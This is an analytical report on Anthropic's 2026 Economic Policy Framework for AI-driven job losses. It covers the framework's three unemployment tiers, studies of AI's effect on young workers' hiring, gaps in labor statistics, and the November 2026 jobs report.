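# Anthropic's Economic Policy Framework on AI job losses, the safety net and the sharing of gains

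## What Anthropic proposed in June 2026

Anthropic's Economic Policy Framework is a fourteen-page set of recommendations to the US government on what to do if artificial intelligence (AI) puts many people out of work. Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the AI model Claude, published it on 10 June 2026. Anthropic (2026) divides the possible damage into three tiers by unemployment rate: about 5%, about 10%, and above historical peaks. Each tier has its own measures, from investment accounts and help for people changing jobs in the lowest to new taxes and a basic income in the highest.

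The unemployment rate is the percentage of the labor force (everyone working or looking for work) that has no job and is looking for one. People who give up looking aren't counted. The latest rate on publication day was 4.3%, according to Huamani (2026) in *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself to pay for the jobs its AI destroys*, so Tier 1 describes roughly the labor market the US already had.

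On the same day, Anthropic (2026) published a companion proposal, the Advanced AI Framework, which asked for laws that would make developers of the most powerful models test them for catastrophic risks, submit to independent evaluation and answer to a government able to block or deter unsafe releases. Anthropic also pledged $350 million for research and fellowships. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the reasoning behind both proposals in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay published that day on a personal website. Amodei explained the timing by saying that Anthropic had until then asked mainly for transparency laws, chip export controls and better data because nothing more seemed achievable. By June policymakers had become more willing to act, but Amodei thought they were still at least a year behind the technology.

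### From a warning to a set of recommendations

About a year before the framework, on 28 May 2025, Amodei told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), a news column, that within one to five years AI might eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise the unemployment rate to 10–20%. His proposed remedies were limited. He wanted to warn people and publish data on how they use Claude, and he suggested a "token tax" (a token is a unit of text that a model processes) that might take 3% of the revenue each time someone pays to use a model.

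A month later, on 27 June 2025, Anthropic (2025) started its Economic Futures Program, which offered research grants of up to $50,000 and invited outsiders to present policy proposals in Washington and London. Anthropic used much of what it received in *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025), dated 14 October, which lists nine policy ideas under three scenarios. Anthropic said the ideas did not necessarily represent its own positions.

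The October list and the June framework both cover scenarios from mild to severe. The main difference is that in June Anthropic made its own recommendations, choosing the ideas it currently finds most promising. In October it presented other people's proposals under their names, such as a $10,000 annual training subsidy for employers from the think tank American Compass. The framework also defines its scenarios with numbers. Its middle case is 10% unemployment, whereas October's was a "moderate acceleration" with measurable wage declines and job losses.

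The June framework includes longer unemployment benefits, wage insurance, capital accounts and basic income, none of which were on the October list. It omits the closing of corporate tax loopholes and a low-rate tax on business wealth. It also omits faster permits for data centers and power lines, which Anthropic had consistently pushed for. Taxes on AI use moved from the moderate scenario in October to the most severe tier in June, among mechanisms that Anthropic does not yet advocate. Anthropic had not endorsed these taxes in October either, though it said they deserved serious study. The headline over Huamani's report, that Anthropic "proposed taxing itself", is therefore too strong.

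### Why sharing would be harder than growth

The possibility behind all this is that AI becomes a general substitute for human labor. Amodei makes the fullest case for it in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from January 2026. The essay starts with how labor markets have coped with machines before. When machines do 90% of a farmer's work, the farmer can do ten times as much of the remaining 10% and produce ten times the output, so wages can rise and the number of farmers may even grow. Amodei ties this to the Jevons paradox, the observation that using a resource more efficiently can increase the total demand for it. Eventually machines do nearly everything on the farm, and people leave for factories and later for offices.

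Amodei thinks a repeat is unlikely, because AI threatens both of those ways of adapting. Developers find the gaps in what a model can do and train the next model to fill them, often within months, so people may not keep the remaining 10% of the work for long. Moving to another occupation is also harder when the technology has broad mental abilities. A graduate shut out of finance could once have tried consulting or law, but AI may disrupt all three at once, and it may also be good at whatever new jobs appear. The speed of the change makes the transition more painful. Amodei also worries that AI is overtaking people of lower intellectual ability first, which would hurt them in every field, and retraining does little about that.

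Amodei addresses several objections and concedes most to the one that adoption will be slow. This is why the forecast for entry-level jobs has a range of one to five years, even though he expects AI capable of most work sooner. Another objection is that, under the theory of comparative advantage, people could still specialize in whatever they are least bad at, even if AI were better at everything. Amodei replies that if AI is thousands of times more productive than humans, tiny transaction costs could make trading with them pointless, and that wages might be very low in any case.

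These arguments are about where the technology is going, and the labor market has not yet borne them out. In May 2026 Amodei was citing the 90% example as grounds for reassurance (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar bloodbath*), but in June he wrote that lasting job loss might be "an intrinsic property of the technology". Peter McCrory, who runs economics at Anthropic, wrote in July that he did not expect AI to make unemployment noticeably higher within a year. Anthropic is more guarded in the framework than Amodei is in his essays. It cites economic models that range from modest productivity growth to a doubling of output with a collapse in wages, and says it cannot tell how much displacement there will be, meaning job loss because AI now does the work or because fewer people can do it with AI.

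If the substitution does happen, output could grow very fast (Amodei has suggested 10–20% a year) while employers need fewer people. The labor share (the part of national income that goes to workers) would fall, and the owners of capital would receive the rest. Governments normally hesitate to redistribute because growth is fragile and taxes can slow it. Amodei suspects that powerful AI would disrupt that trade-off and leave the economy stuck in "hypergrowth, hyper-inequality", where the hard part is sharing the gains with everyone. He concludes that governments should readily accept some waste in programs that keep people employed, since AI's productivity gains are likely to cover it.

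That conclusion depends on the gains producing tax revenue at about the time the jobs disappear, and Anthropic admits they may not. The US could enter a period of job losses with large deficits. If the losses also coincided with inflation or a fiscal crisis, the government would have to rely on measures that need no new spending, such as regulatory changes or mandatory private insurance.

In the meantime, the framework's policies are meant to give workers, firms and governments time to adapt, and policymakers time to see whether they need the next tier. Amodei was blunter in January, saying that "in the end AI will be able to do everything" and that he hoped AI itself would by then help restructure markets.

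### Aims and values

Anthropic opens the framework with its values. The company says it is not seeking to displace workers and is working to prevent or minimize displacement, though the technology may cause some regardless. It calls financial support necessary but insufficient, because there is "dignity in work", and wants society to keep looking for ways to maintain full employment. It also says that people are more than their jobs and may one day work far less. Most of the document is about money, which Anthropic considers the more tractable problem.

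The measures have two aims, stability and adaptability. Stability means keeping household incomes and spending up, so that job losses in one place do not weaken the rest of the economy. Adaptability means helping people into more durable work and, where possible, slowing the losses. Unemployment insurance (UI) serves both aims. This joint federal and state system pays weekly benefits for a limited time to eligible workers who lose their jobs, which supports spending and gives them time to find a job that suits them. As disruption deepens, the balance shifts toward income support and redistribution.

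How long a measure should last depends on the form the disruption takes. Governments can withdraw support after a temporary shock, once the labor market recovers, but an enduring restructuring would keep demand for human labor much lower and require more permanent responses. Anthropic acknowledges that the two cases can call for conflicting measures. Paying people for being in work helps in a temporary shock, but in an enduring restructuring it could entrench a link between income and employment that society may need to loosen. Anthropic promises to flag the measures with this problem, but doesn't do so in any entry in the first two tiers. Tier 3 even expands wage insurance, which pays only people who have taken a new job.

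### The three tiers

Before any of the tiers, Anthropic wants better statistics on AI use and its effects on work, including mandatory reporting by AI companies, a small government unit to watch for early signals, and modern computer systems for unemployment insurance. The tiers then build on one another, as shown below. "Pre-distribution", in the first row, means giving people assets so that they already own something when their wages fall, whereas redistribution takes income from some people and gives it to others after the market has paid everyone.

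| Tier | Measure | How it would work | How firmly Anthropic backs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tier 1**, about 5% unemployment | Pre-distributive capital accounts | Extend the new federal investment accounts for newborns to young adults, then exposed workers, then all working-age adults; allow AI company shares in them | Firmly; its main Tier 1 measure, to start before disruption is visible |
| | Wage insurance | Top up pay, for a limited time and up to a cap, when a displaced worker takes a lower-paid job | Recommends; notes good US results and weaker ones in Canada and Germany |
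| | Occupational licensing reform | Pay states to make licensed occupations easier to enter | Recommends, with no stated doubts |
| | Retention tax incentives | Give multi-year tax credits to firms that move workers into new roles when they adopt AI | Recommends; warns of fraud and of propping up weak firms |
| | Workforce training grants | Fund training tied to particular employers and sectors | Recommends; calls the record of traditional government retraining mixed |
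| | Job matching infrastructure | Build AI-powered platforms that match people to jobs by skill | Recommends; expects modest effects |
| **Tier 2**, about 10% | Expanded UI | Lengthen benefits automatically, under the same rule in every state | Firmly as the priority; says governments "should consider" the new trigger |
| | Sector-specific transition support | Help workers in hard-hit industries with income, retraining, job search and relocation | Recommends; leaves the contents open |
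| | Basic-needs relief | Pay a monthly sum to people who have exhausted UI or cannot find a first job, and more to those who take shortage jobs | Recommends; undecided between a new program and a larger old one |
| | Managing the pace of displacement | Use regulation and incentives to slow job losses at firms | Conditionally; "would support" it if disruption outruns the economy's ability to adapt, and only if it binds all firms |
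| **Tier 3**, above historical peaks | Longer UI | Extend benefits as conditions worsen, moving toward one common floor | Tentatively; "should consider" |
| | Larger wage insurance | Raise the caps and lengthen the payments | Tentatively, as above |
| | Broader basic-needs relief | Include underemployed people and those who never qualified for UI | Tentatively, as above |
| | New revenue | Raise capital gains tax; tax consumption; tax AI use by tokens, computing power or revenue; fund "digital dividends" from taxes on the digital sector | Names candidates only |
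| | New redistribution | Universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone); public funds that own AI investments; workers' shares in AI enterprises; much larger capital accounts | Names candidates only |
| | Public investment in human-facing work | Pay for more jobs in community roles that AI may be slower to replace | Proposes as a direction; gives no amount |

Anthropic calls everything in Tier 3 its current view of the directions most worth exploring, and says it is "not yet ready to advocate specific policies" on new taxes and redistribution. Its support is therefore firmest for the policies meant for the mildest disruption. The 10–20% unemployment that Amodei forecast in 2025 would reach at least Tier 2. Depending on which historical peak is used for comparison, it might reach Tier 3, where Anthropic has the least to recommend.

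Part of the reason is that Anthropic fitted the recommendations to AI that exists now or will arrive within about a year. Amodei looks further ahead. In January, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported, he wrote that if progress continued, AI would be better than humans at essentially everything within a few years. The caution is defensible, since nobody has run a modern economy under Tier 3 conditions and a detailed plan would be mostly guesswork. Anthropic's later modeling also makes that tier look like an extreme case. *Scenarios for our Economic Future*, its set of projections for 2030, shows unemployment staying within its historical range even when AI roughly doubles the normal growth rate. Wages and job prospects for knowledge workers suffer only when growth is faster than anything in economic history.

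### The United States and other countries

Anthropic says the framework focuses on the US because the company has its headquarters there and people use Claude more there than in any other country. It intends the principles (prepare institutions early, share the gains, and modernize the systems workers depend on) to apply globally, but offers no tiers or measures for other countries. It says the right mix of measures will depend on each country's labor law, its social contract and where companies develop the models.

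The framework's one concrete request to other governments is that they invest now in ways to identify people, pay them and collect revenue. Only 52% of the world's population has any social protection, according to an International Labour Organization figure that Anthropic cites, and many existing systems could not absorb a fast shock. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a company announcement that shares its title with Amodei's essay, Anthropic said it hoped to see these questions on the agenda of the G7 and of an AI summit in Geneva. Amodei adds that employment crises can spread across borders, and wants democracies to coordinate their support for workers. Neither explains how a country would pay for that support if its workers lost their jobs to models whose profits, and perhaps most of whose taxes, go to the United States.

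## Measuring whether AI is displacing workers

Anthropic ties its tiers to the unemployment rate, which does not show whether AI is the reason people are out of work. So it first asks the government to measure AI's effects. It wants more money for statistical agencies, steady funding for surveys about AI, and a requirement that AI labs, including Anthropic, and other firms report how they deploy AI and how this affects their workforce. It prefers figures that statisticians can observe directly, such as how many people use AI, how intensively they use it, and how productive workers are at different levels of adoption.

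A small government unit would interpret the results. Its staff would track AI's spread through the economy by sector, stress-test the institutions that would have to absorb a shock, and flag early signals that should trigger a policy response. Anthropic compares the unit to the Council of Economic Advisers, which the government created for the transition after the Second World War. Anthropic does not specify the unit's budget, which agency would host it, or how large a firm must be before it has to report.

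### What the existing surveys miss

The official unemployment rate comes from the Current Population Survey (CPS), which interviews a sample of households every month. The sample is large enough for the country as a whole but too small to track a group like software developers aged 22 to 25. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* that CPS estimates were very noisy when split by age and occupation.

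The CPS also has weak data on people who are just starting out. Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026) notes that the survey classifies unemployed people by their last job, so many new entrants are not assigned to any occupation. Others stop looking for work and are no longer counted as unemployed.

The American Community Survey reaches far more people, but its results come out only once a year. The Census Bureau also revised the population estimates behind the 2024 edition so heavily that it advises users to compare percentages instead of totals where possible, but a study of lost jobs needs totals. The main government surveys of employers either leave out workers' ages and occupations or are too imprecise for small groups. Job advertisements are quicker to collect, but generative AI may lead employers to post more jobs that they have little intention of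 filling. Official statistics can also miss jobs that new technologies create, according to Brookings' *Traditional labor market data isn’t keeping up* (2026).

### How an exposure comparison works

Researchers mostly get around these gaps by comparing occupations in which AI can do a lot of the work with occupations in which it can do little. They break each occupation into tasks using O\*NET, a Labor Department database of around 800 occupations, and then score each task. One widely used scale assigns a score of 1 if a language model alone could make the task at least twice as fast, 0.5 if the model would need extra software to do so, and 0 otherwise. An occupation's AI exposure is the average score of its tasks.

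Researchers then rank the occupations by exposure to AI and usually divide them into five groups. They choose a starting date, typically November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and compare how employment has changed since then in the more and less exposed groups.

The comparison cancels out anything that affects both groups equally, such as a general slowdown. It is misleading if something other than AI has hit the exposed occupations harder, and it misses any harm that AI does to all workers at once. Because it measures only the gap between the groups, it also exaggerates the number of jobs lost if people who cannot get an exposed job take a less exposed one instead, since this lowers employment in the first group and raises it in the second.

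### Young workers in the payroll records

Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran this comparison on records from ADP, a payroll company. Their sample covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month, at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed fifths of occupations fell by about 11% after November 2022, while in the other three fifths it grew by about 10%. If employment in the exposed occupations had grown at the same rate as in the others, it would have risen from 100 to 110 instead of falling to 89, a shortfall of 19%.

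The shortfall was 15% in July 2025 by the same measure. The study's 2025 versions, one of which Anthropic cites in the framework, reported 13% and later 16%. Those figures aren't comparable with the 19% because they came from a model that adjusts for shocks to individual firms.

Experienced workers show no similar gap. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth, so the records contain no sign of widespread job loss. The gap opened because employers hired fewer young people into exposed occupations, not because young people already in them left or lost their jobs more often than before. This is weak evidence that workers are being displaced from jobs they had, and better evidence that these occupations are becoming harder to enter. People who were never hired into them have not lost a job there that unemployment insurance could cover.

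The best clue that AI is responsible comes from how people use it. Anthropic's usage data distinguish between conversations where people hand a task over to Claude (automated use) and those where they work through it together (collaborative use). Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that for each standard deviation (a common measure of spread) of additional automated use in an occupation, employment growth for the youngest workers was about 10 percentage points lower. Collaborative use had no such link, and the link with automated use weakened steadily with age. Interest rates and remote work don't easily explain that pattern.

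Government records show a similar pattern. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker 2026), a Census Bureau working paper, compares industries within each state using data that match workers to their employers. Employment of 22–24-year-olds in the most AI-exposed fifth of industries fell by 12% over the ten quarters after ChatGPT appeared, mainly because hiring dropped. The hiring rate had largely recovered by early 2025, though on a smaller base of jobs. This recovery is slightly hard to reconcile with the ADP data, in which the gap was still widening in 2026.

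*Graduating Into Disruption* (Orr, Tucker and Warren, 2026) includes people who have no occupation yet by giving each college major an exposure score, based on the jobs its recent graduates took before language models spread. According to the version the Census Bureau published in September, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points for the most exposed new graduates and earnings by 13%, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors. Brynjolfsson and colleagues saw little change in base pay. Both findings can be true if young people are ending up in lower-paying jobs while the pay for any given job stays about the same.

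### What else could explain the gap

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. Technology firms had over-hired during the pandemic, and remote work may have made junior workers harder to train. To test these explanations, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI with the least exposed fifth, then adjusted for other differences between occupations. These are their estimates for workers aged 22 to 25, from November 2022 to June 2026.

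| Adjustment | Employment change relative to the least exposed fifth |
|---|---|
| None | −17.9 percentage points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 |
| Remote work | −15.2 |
| Share of college graduates | −9.1 |
| All three together | −8.0, no longer statistically significant |

Interest rates make almost no difference here, although the measure of sensitivity to them predates 2020 and may not capture how the 2022 rate increases affected office work. Tucker allows for a larger effect, attributing up to a quarter of the relative fall in young people's employment to monetary policy.

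Education is the serious problem, because adjusting for it halves the estimate, from roughly 18 points to 9. The pandemic may have damaged recent graduates' schooling, and employers may have noticed, which would be a reason to adjust. But AI is also best at the codified knowledge that colleges teach, so adjusting for education may remove part of the effect the researchers are trying to measure. They treat the two figures as the ends of a range, which seems fair.

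Over-hiring explains some of the decline but probably not most of it. The most exposed occupations gained about 13 points on the least exposed by mid-2020 and have since lost about 30. The first 13 points of that fall had reversed the pandemic boom by late 2022, and the remaining 17 came later. Excluding technology firms and computer occupations hardly changes the results.

Tucker found that hiring fell immediately after ChatGPT's release, when few companies can have reorganized around AI. Research summarized in Windfall Trust's *Brief #14* (2026), a newsletter on the economics of AI, found that only 5% of the large companies in the S&P 500 had adopted AI in 2022, compared with 21% in 2025. Managers may have held back on hiring in anticipation of AI, but some of the early decline probably had causes other than AI.

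ADP's sample also overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap for young workers was about 13 points in the ADP data but only 2 in the American Community Survey, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The two sources agree closely in professional, information and financial services (23 points and 21). Most of the disagreement comes from education, health care and public administration. The 19% figure is therefore a reasonable guide to white-collar industries but a poor one to the whole economy.

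Another approach is to compare firms that use AI heavily with firms that don't. The expense-management company Ramp and the data provider Revelio Labs found that heavy adopters increased both their total and their early-career headcount by 10–12% relative to similar firms that were slower to adopt. Guy Lichtinger and Seyed Hosseini of Harvard object that growing firms buy more of everything, including AI, so AI may not have caused the hiring. Windfall Trust adds that the adopters may simply be taking market share from rivals, in which case total employment might not rise.

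### Studies that find little or no effect

Massenkoff and McCrory changed both the measure of exposure and the outcome. To measure what AI is actually doing at work, they count a task only if it is theoretically feasible for a language model and appears often enough in work-related Claude use. They give automated use full weight and collaborative use half weight. An occupation's coverage is the average across its tasks, weighted by the share of working time each one takes. Computer programmers have the highest coverage, at 75%, while 30% of workers, including cooks and bartenders, have none. In computing and mathematical occupations, language models could theoretically speed up 94% of tasks, but Claude covered only 33%.

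The study's main outcome is unemployment, because fewer openings in one occupation do little harm if people find work in another. It uses the Current Population Survey (CPS) to compare the quarter of workers most exposed to AI with those who have no exposure. The difference between the two groups' unemployment rates has barely changed since ChatGPT's release. By the study's rough estimate, this method could detect a rise of about one percentage point. It would detect a white-collar version of the Great Recession, which would double unemployment in the exposed group from 3% to 6%, but it could miss gradual job losses.

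They did find a possible effect on hiring. The rate at which people aged 22 to 25 started new jobs in exposed occupations was 14% lower on average after ChatGPT's release than in 2022. This result is barely statistically significant. Some of the young people who didn't start these jobs may have stayed in their old ones or returned to education.

Studies that average over workers of all ages can miss an effect on the youngest. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the ADP sample, so even a steep fall in their employment barely changes the total. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* looks specifically at young graduates and still concludes that AI exposure does not appear to be driving their weak job market. The institute also notes that a larger share of them worked in jobs that need no degree as recently as 2017 than do today, which is hard to reconcile with a sudden collapse.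 Writing for Brookings in 2025, researchers at Yale's Budget Lab reported that the mix of occupations had stayed broadly stable in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release.

Taken together, the studies rule out mass displacement up to mid-2026. AI has more likely than not had a moderate effect on young people's hiring, but the size of that effect is very uncertain.

### The missing white-collar jobs

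The Burning Glass Institute, a labor market research group, and RAISE US, which former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo co-founded, used a simpler method in a November 2026 estimate. Irwin and Brown (2026) report in *1m+ missing jobs* that the researchers extended the 2005–19 growth trend in white-collar employment to the present, which gives about 33.4 million jobs. The actual number is about 31.9 million, or 1.5 million fewer. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

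The researchers say that employers never hired the missing workers, which fits the payroll evidence. They also found that in the year to June 2026, entry-level jobs' share of postings was 3–8% below its 2021–26 average in industries with widespread AI use, but almost unchanged in the broader economy.

But the 1.5 million is a gap from a trend line, and any change since 2019 could have contributed to it, including the higher interest rates and the unwinding of pandemic hiring that the researchers mention. In February the Burning Glass Institute's *Rough time for office workers* (2026) dated the job losses in finance, information and business services to late 2022, and listed over-hiring and streamlining alongside automation as causes. Without a comparison group to separate these causes, the figure is better read as the size of the white-collar slowdown than as the number of jobs lost to AI.

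### What Claude's usage data can show

Much of this research depends on the Anthropic Economic Index, in which the company regularly publishes data on how people use Claude. The January 2026 edition drew on an anonymized sample of 2 million conversations from its free and paid services, according to Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026). Claude sorts the conversations by task and by whether the user is automating the work or collaborating on it. Recent editions also cover businesses that connect their own software to the model.

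The Index is good at showing which tasks people bring to Claude and how these change over time and differ between states. This usage also seems to be related to job prospects. For every 10 percentage points of additional coverage in Massenkoff and McCrory's measure, the government's forecast of an occupation's growth to 2034 is 0.6 percentage points lower. Theoretical exposure alone has no such relationship with the forecasts.

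The Index cannot show whether an employer cut a position, created one or changed nothing after a conversation, because its data contain only the conversation. The data also leave out other companies' models, so if pharmacies use a competitor's model to process refills, that work looks untouched by AI. A change in the Index can mean that the economy has changed or just that Anthropic has gained a different kind of customer. Anthropic concedes that one company's data "cannot tell the whole story".

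The research shares this weakness, because Massenkoff and McCrory rely on Claude data, and so do Brynjolfsson and colleagues for their comparison of automated and collaborative use. The two sets of results are therefore less independent than they look. If Anthropic's competitors had to publish equivalent figures, researchers could check whether the findings hold for AI in general.

### Whether McCrory contradicts Amodei

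In July 2026 McCrory summarized 18 months of Anthropic's economic research in an essay on X and wrote that "we don't see significant impact of AI on the U.S. labor market", at least not yet. As evidence, Lichtenberg reports that unemployment was 4.2% in June, there were about as many job openings as unemployed people, and employment among people of prime working age was close to its highest in decades. Updated data still showed no relative rise in unemployment among workers whose tasks people often automate with Claude.

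McCrory's explanation is that AI mostly amplifies what skilled people can do. No job in O\*NET has all its tasks handled by Claude, and users with more expertise succeed more often and recover better from the model's errors. Peregian Digital Hub's *Why AI adoption hasn't yet moved the US labour market* (2026), a summary of the essay, adds his point that people have more success with Claude after six months of practice, which would be surprising if the model could do the work alone. McCrory also notes that labor productivity has grown by 2.0% a year since early 2022, up from 1.6% before the pandemic.

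Unemployment had not surged by the earliest date in Amodei's 2025 forecast, but the forecast runs until May 2030. McCrory's forecast reaches only to July 2027, so a sharp increase after that would be consistent with both. The two men agree that young workers in occupations exposed to AI are the most vulnerable. McCrory accepts that hiring of these workers has weakened, but he finds it hard to separate the effect of AI from the effects of tighter monetary policy, remote work and the slowdown after the pandemic.

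The main disagreement is over whether AI replaces workers or makes them more productive. McCrory's data support the second view for the models people have used so far. His point about O\*NET is weaker than it seems, because an employer can cut staff without automating every task. In *The AI Labor Debate*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Tawil (2026) gives the example of four cashiers replaced by four checkout kiosks and one attendant, which leaves three people out of work even though the attendant's job remains. Amodei's warning is about models that do not exist yet, so labor market data from 2026 cannot settle whether he is right. McCrory grants that future models may substitute for people more. He writes that if AI began to automate innovation itself, standard economic models would allow for something like the singularity, meaning runaway growth.

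### What reporting duties would add

ADP removes its client firms' names before researchers see the data, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not check whether the firms that stopped hiring junior workers were the ones using AI. A duty to report AI use could make that check possible if statisticians could link the reports to payrolls. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the ideal data would be frequent records on all workers, with their ages and occupations. The metrics Anthropic names mostly cover use and productivity. Figures on hiring by age and occupation would be at least as valuable, because an effect seems to be appearing in hiring.

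Better records would let researchers see whether a firm grew before or after it adopted AI, and compare firms that were on similar paths before one of them adopted it. They would not remove the problem that growing firms also buy AI.

In November 2025, Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, which would make large companies and federal agencies report AI-related layoffs to the Labor Department every quarter. Since March 2025, New York State has asked employers that file notice of a mass layoff whether automation contributed to it. The White House wants to track how AI is affecting job tasks, according to the newsletter Work Shift.

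These reports rely on employers to say why they cut jobs, and firms have reasons to overstate or understate AI's role. Blaming AI can make a firm look modern to investors, but it can also anger staff and politicians. New York's question also misses firms that stop recruiting graduates, because they have no layoff to report.

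## Deciding when stronger measures should start

A government that could see displacement coming would still have to decide how much displacement justifies the next set of measures. Anthropic ties that decision mainly to the unemployment rate, because people understand it, statisticians publish it regularly and it directly reflects the state of the labor market.

But people can keep their jobs while their pay, security and working conditions get worse, so Anthropic wants governments to watch four other signals as well. Labor force participation, the share of adults who are working or looking for work, falls when people give up looking. Underemployment rises when people who want full-time work can only get part-time hours. Wages can drop without job losses, and the labor share, the portion of national income that goes to workers, can fall even while wages rise if profits rise faster.

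The extra signals matter because the official unemployment rate misses some people who have lost their jobs. *The Employment Situation* (2026), the Bureau of Labor Statistics' monthly jobs release, counts anyone who did any paid work in the survey week as employed, so a laid-off analyst who drives a taxi one evening a week does not raise the unemployment rate. A laid-off analyst who has not actively looked for a job in the past four weeks normally does not raise it either.

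### What the tiers leave open

Anthropic sets no threshold for any of the four extra signals. If participation and wages were both falling while unemployment stayed at 4%, a government following the framework would not know whether to start Tier 2. Anthropic also doesn't say how many months a reading must last before it counts, or when a government should return to a lower tier.

The framework also has no rule for unemployment rates between about 5% and about 10%. The difference between those rates is some 8.5 million people, and unemployment peaked within that range in most American recessions since the Second World War. Only the recessions of 1981–82, 2007–09 and 2020 took it to 10%, so the Tier 2 figure fits an unusually bad recession, though Anthropic labels the tier "recession-level disruption".

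Anthropic may mean the tiers as points on a scale, with responses growing as conditions worsen. It writes of "calibrating" responses to severity, which is flexible but leaves politicians to decide the timing during a crisis. Anthropic itself makes a similar criticism of the present system for extending unemployment benefits, in which extensions can start late and Congress has repeatedly had to add emergency ones.

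Tier 3 starts when unemployment exceeds "historical peaks", and the US has several to choose from:

| Peak | Unemployment rate | What it would mean for Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1933 | About 25% (a later estimate) | The US could have 20% unemployment and still be in Tier 2 |
| Late 1982 | 10.8% | Tier 3 would start less than a point above Tier 2 |
| October 2009 | 10.0% | Tiers 2 and 3 would start at almost the same rate |
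| April 2020 | 14.8% | Tier 3 would start about five points above Tier 2 |

Anthropic describes Tier 3 as unemployment at levels "never before sustained", which suggests that the brief spike of 2020 shouldn't count. Taken literally, the phrase points to the 1930s, when unemployment stayed above 14% for most of the decade. Gizmodo's headline, *What Happens If AI Causes 25% Unemployment?*, also uses a figure from the Depression, though Anthropic never gives it. The choice of threshold matters because Tier 2 offers mostly temporary support, while Tier 3 contains the new taxes and the basic income.

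The last omission is a test of whether AI caused the job losses. Anthropic wants responses to match the severity of "AI-driven" disruption, but the unemployment rate includes people who are out of work for any reason, so a banking crisis could trigger Tier 2 just as easily as AI could. This hardly matters for some measures, such as longer unemployment benefits, which help a person who lost a job in a credit crunch as much as one whose employer bought an AI system. It matters much more for rules that slow the adoption of AI, because they would do harm and little good in a slump that AI had not caused.

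A test for whether AI caused job losses would be hard to write. Anthropic's labor market researchers point out that cause is easiest to establish when an effect is large and sudden, as in the early weeks of the Covid-19 pandemic, and AI's effects may be smaller or more gradual. Comparing occupations that are more and less exposed to AI could help, but researchers still disagree about what existing comparisons show. A sensible compromise would be to require evidence of AI's role only for measures that restrict or tax AI, and to let income support start without it.

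### The November 2026 jobs report

The latest jobs figures, published on 4 December, show that a lot can change in the labor market without setting off the trigger. *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027* (Carbonaro, 2026) reports that the unemployment rate was 4.0%, down from 4.5% a year earlier, and that 6.9 million people were unemployed, down from 7.8 million. By Anthropic's main measure, the labor market had improved and the US was comfortably in Tier 1.

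Yet the economy lost 6,000 jobs in November, when analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000. The labor force shrank by about 178,000 that month and by 1 million over the year, according to *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026). The number of unemployed people fell by 0.9 million over the same year, almost entirely because the labor force shrank, while the number of people in work barely changed.

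Suppose the missing million had all stayed in the labor force and were looking for jobs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 170.7 million people in the labor force in October, which leaves about 170.5 million after November's fall. The adjusted rate is then:

(6.9 million + 1 million) ÷ (170.5 million + 1 million) ≈ 4.6%

The labor force participation rate fell from 62.5% to 61.8% over the year, according to official data in Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026). If it had stayed at 62.5%, the labor force would be about 1.9 million larger, and counting all those people as unemployed would raise the unemployment rate to 5.1%. The gap is bigger than a million because the survey's estimate of the adult population has gone up.

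Both adjusted rates overstate hidden unemployment, because many people left the labor force for reasons other than a shortage of jobs. In *Hiring Has Stalled. Why Is Unemployment Falling?*, the economist Justin Wolfers (2026) attributes the decline in participation mainly to ageing and immigration. The baby boomers are retiring, and by one estimate more people left the US than arrived in 2025. Part of the decline may also be statistical. The Bureau updates its population estimates every January, which makes comparisons with earlier months less reliable, and 0.3 points of the decline came between December and January.

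When the labor force is smaller, weak hiring doesn't necessarily mean rising unemployment. The economy used to need about 100,000 new jobs a month to keep unemployment steady. Wolfers collects current estimates from several institutions, which range from slightly below zero to 77,000. Job growth averaged 47,000 a month from September to November, which would be enough under most of them. Still, since 2000, unemployment has fallen only once before in a quarter with job growth this weak.

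Economists disagreed about the same report. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics called it "awesomely strong", arguing that most people who want a job already have one. Heather Long of Navy Federal Credit Union called it "shockingly weak" and described an economy stuck with little hiring and little firing. The report can't show whether AI is reducing the demand for workers, because retirement and lower immigration could be reducing the supply at the same time, leaving the unemployment rate much as it is now.

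At Tier 2's 10% unemployment, about 17 million people in a labor force of today's size would be looking for work, 10 million more than in November. The Great Recession added roughly 8 million people to the unemployed.

### An early warning or a trusted number

The Windfall Trust objects that unemployment is the wrong measure. If employers respond to AI mainly by hiring less, many of the people affected will leave the labor force, never enter it or settle for too few hours. The unemployment rate would then be a "lagged lower bound" on the number of people harmed. The Trust suggests that hiring and labor force participation might be better. It adds that a focus on hiring would draw attention away from protecting people who already have jobs, the purpose of Anthropic's proposed tax credits for retaining workers.

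The payroll studies support this objection, since they found a gap in young people's hiring without a matching wave of layoffs. Even if 10 million people lost their jobs, the unemployment rate would reach only about 8%, still short of Tier 2, if a third of them stopped looking for work. Those who stopped looking would not be counted as unemployed or as part of the labor force.

A broader measure would count some of them. In October, 6.0 million people outside the labor force said they wanted a job. Of these, 1.6 million were available and had looked for one in the past year, though not in the past four weeks. Another 4.8 million people were working part-time because they couldn't get full-time hours. Adding the 1.6 million and the 4.8 million to the unemployed gives a rate of about 7.9% for October, compared with the official 4.1%. A government using the broader rate would need thresholds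 other than 5% and 10%, because that rate is higher under the same conditions.

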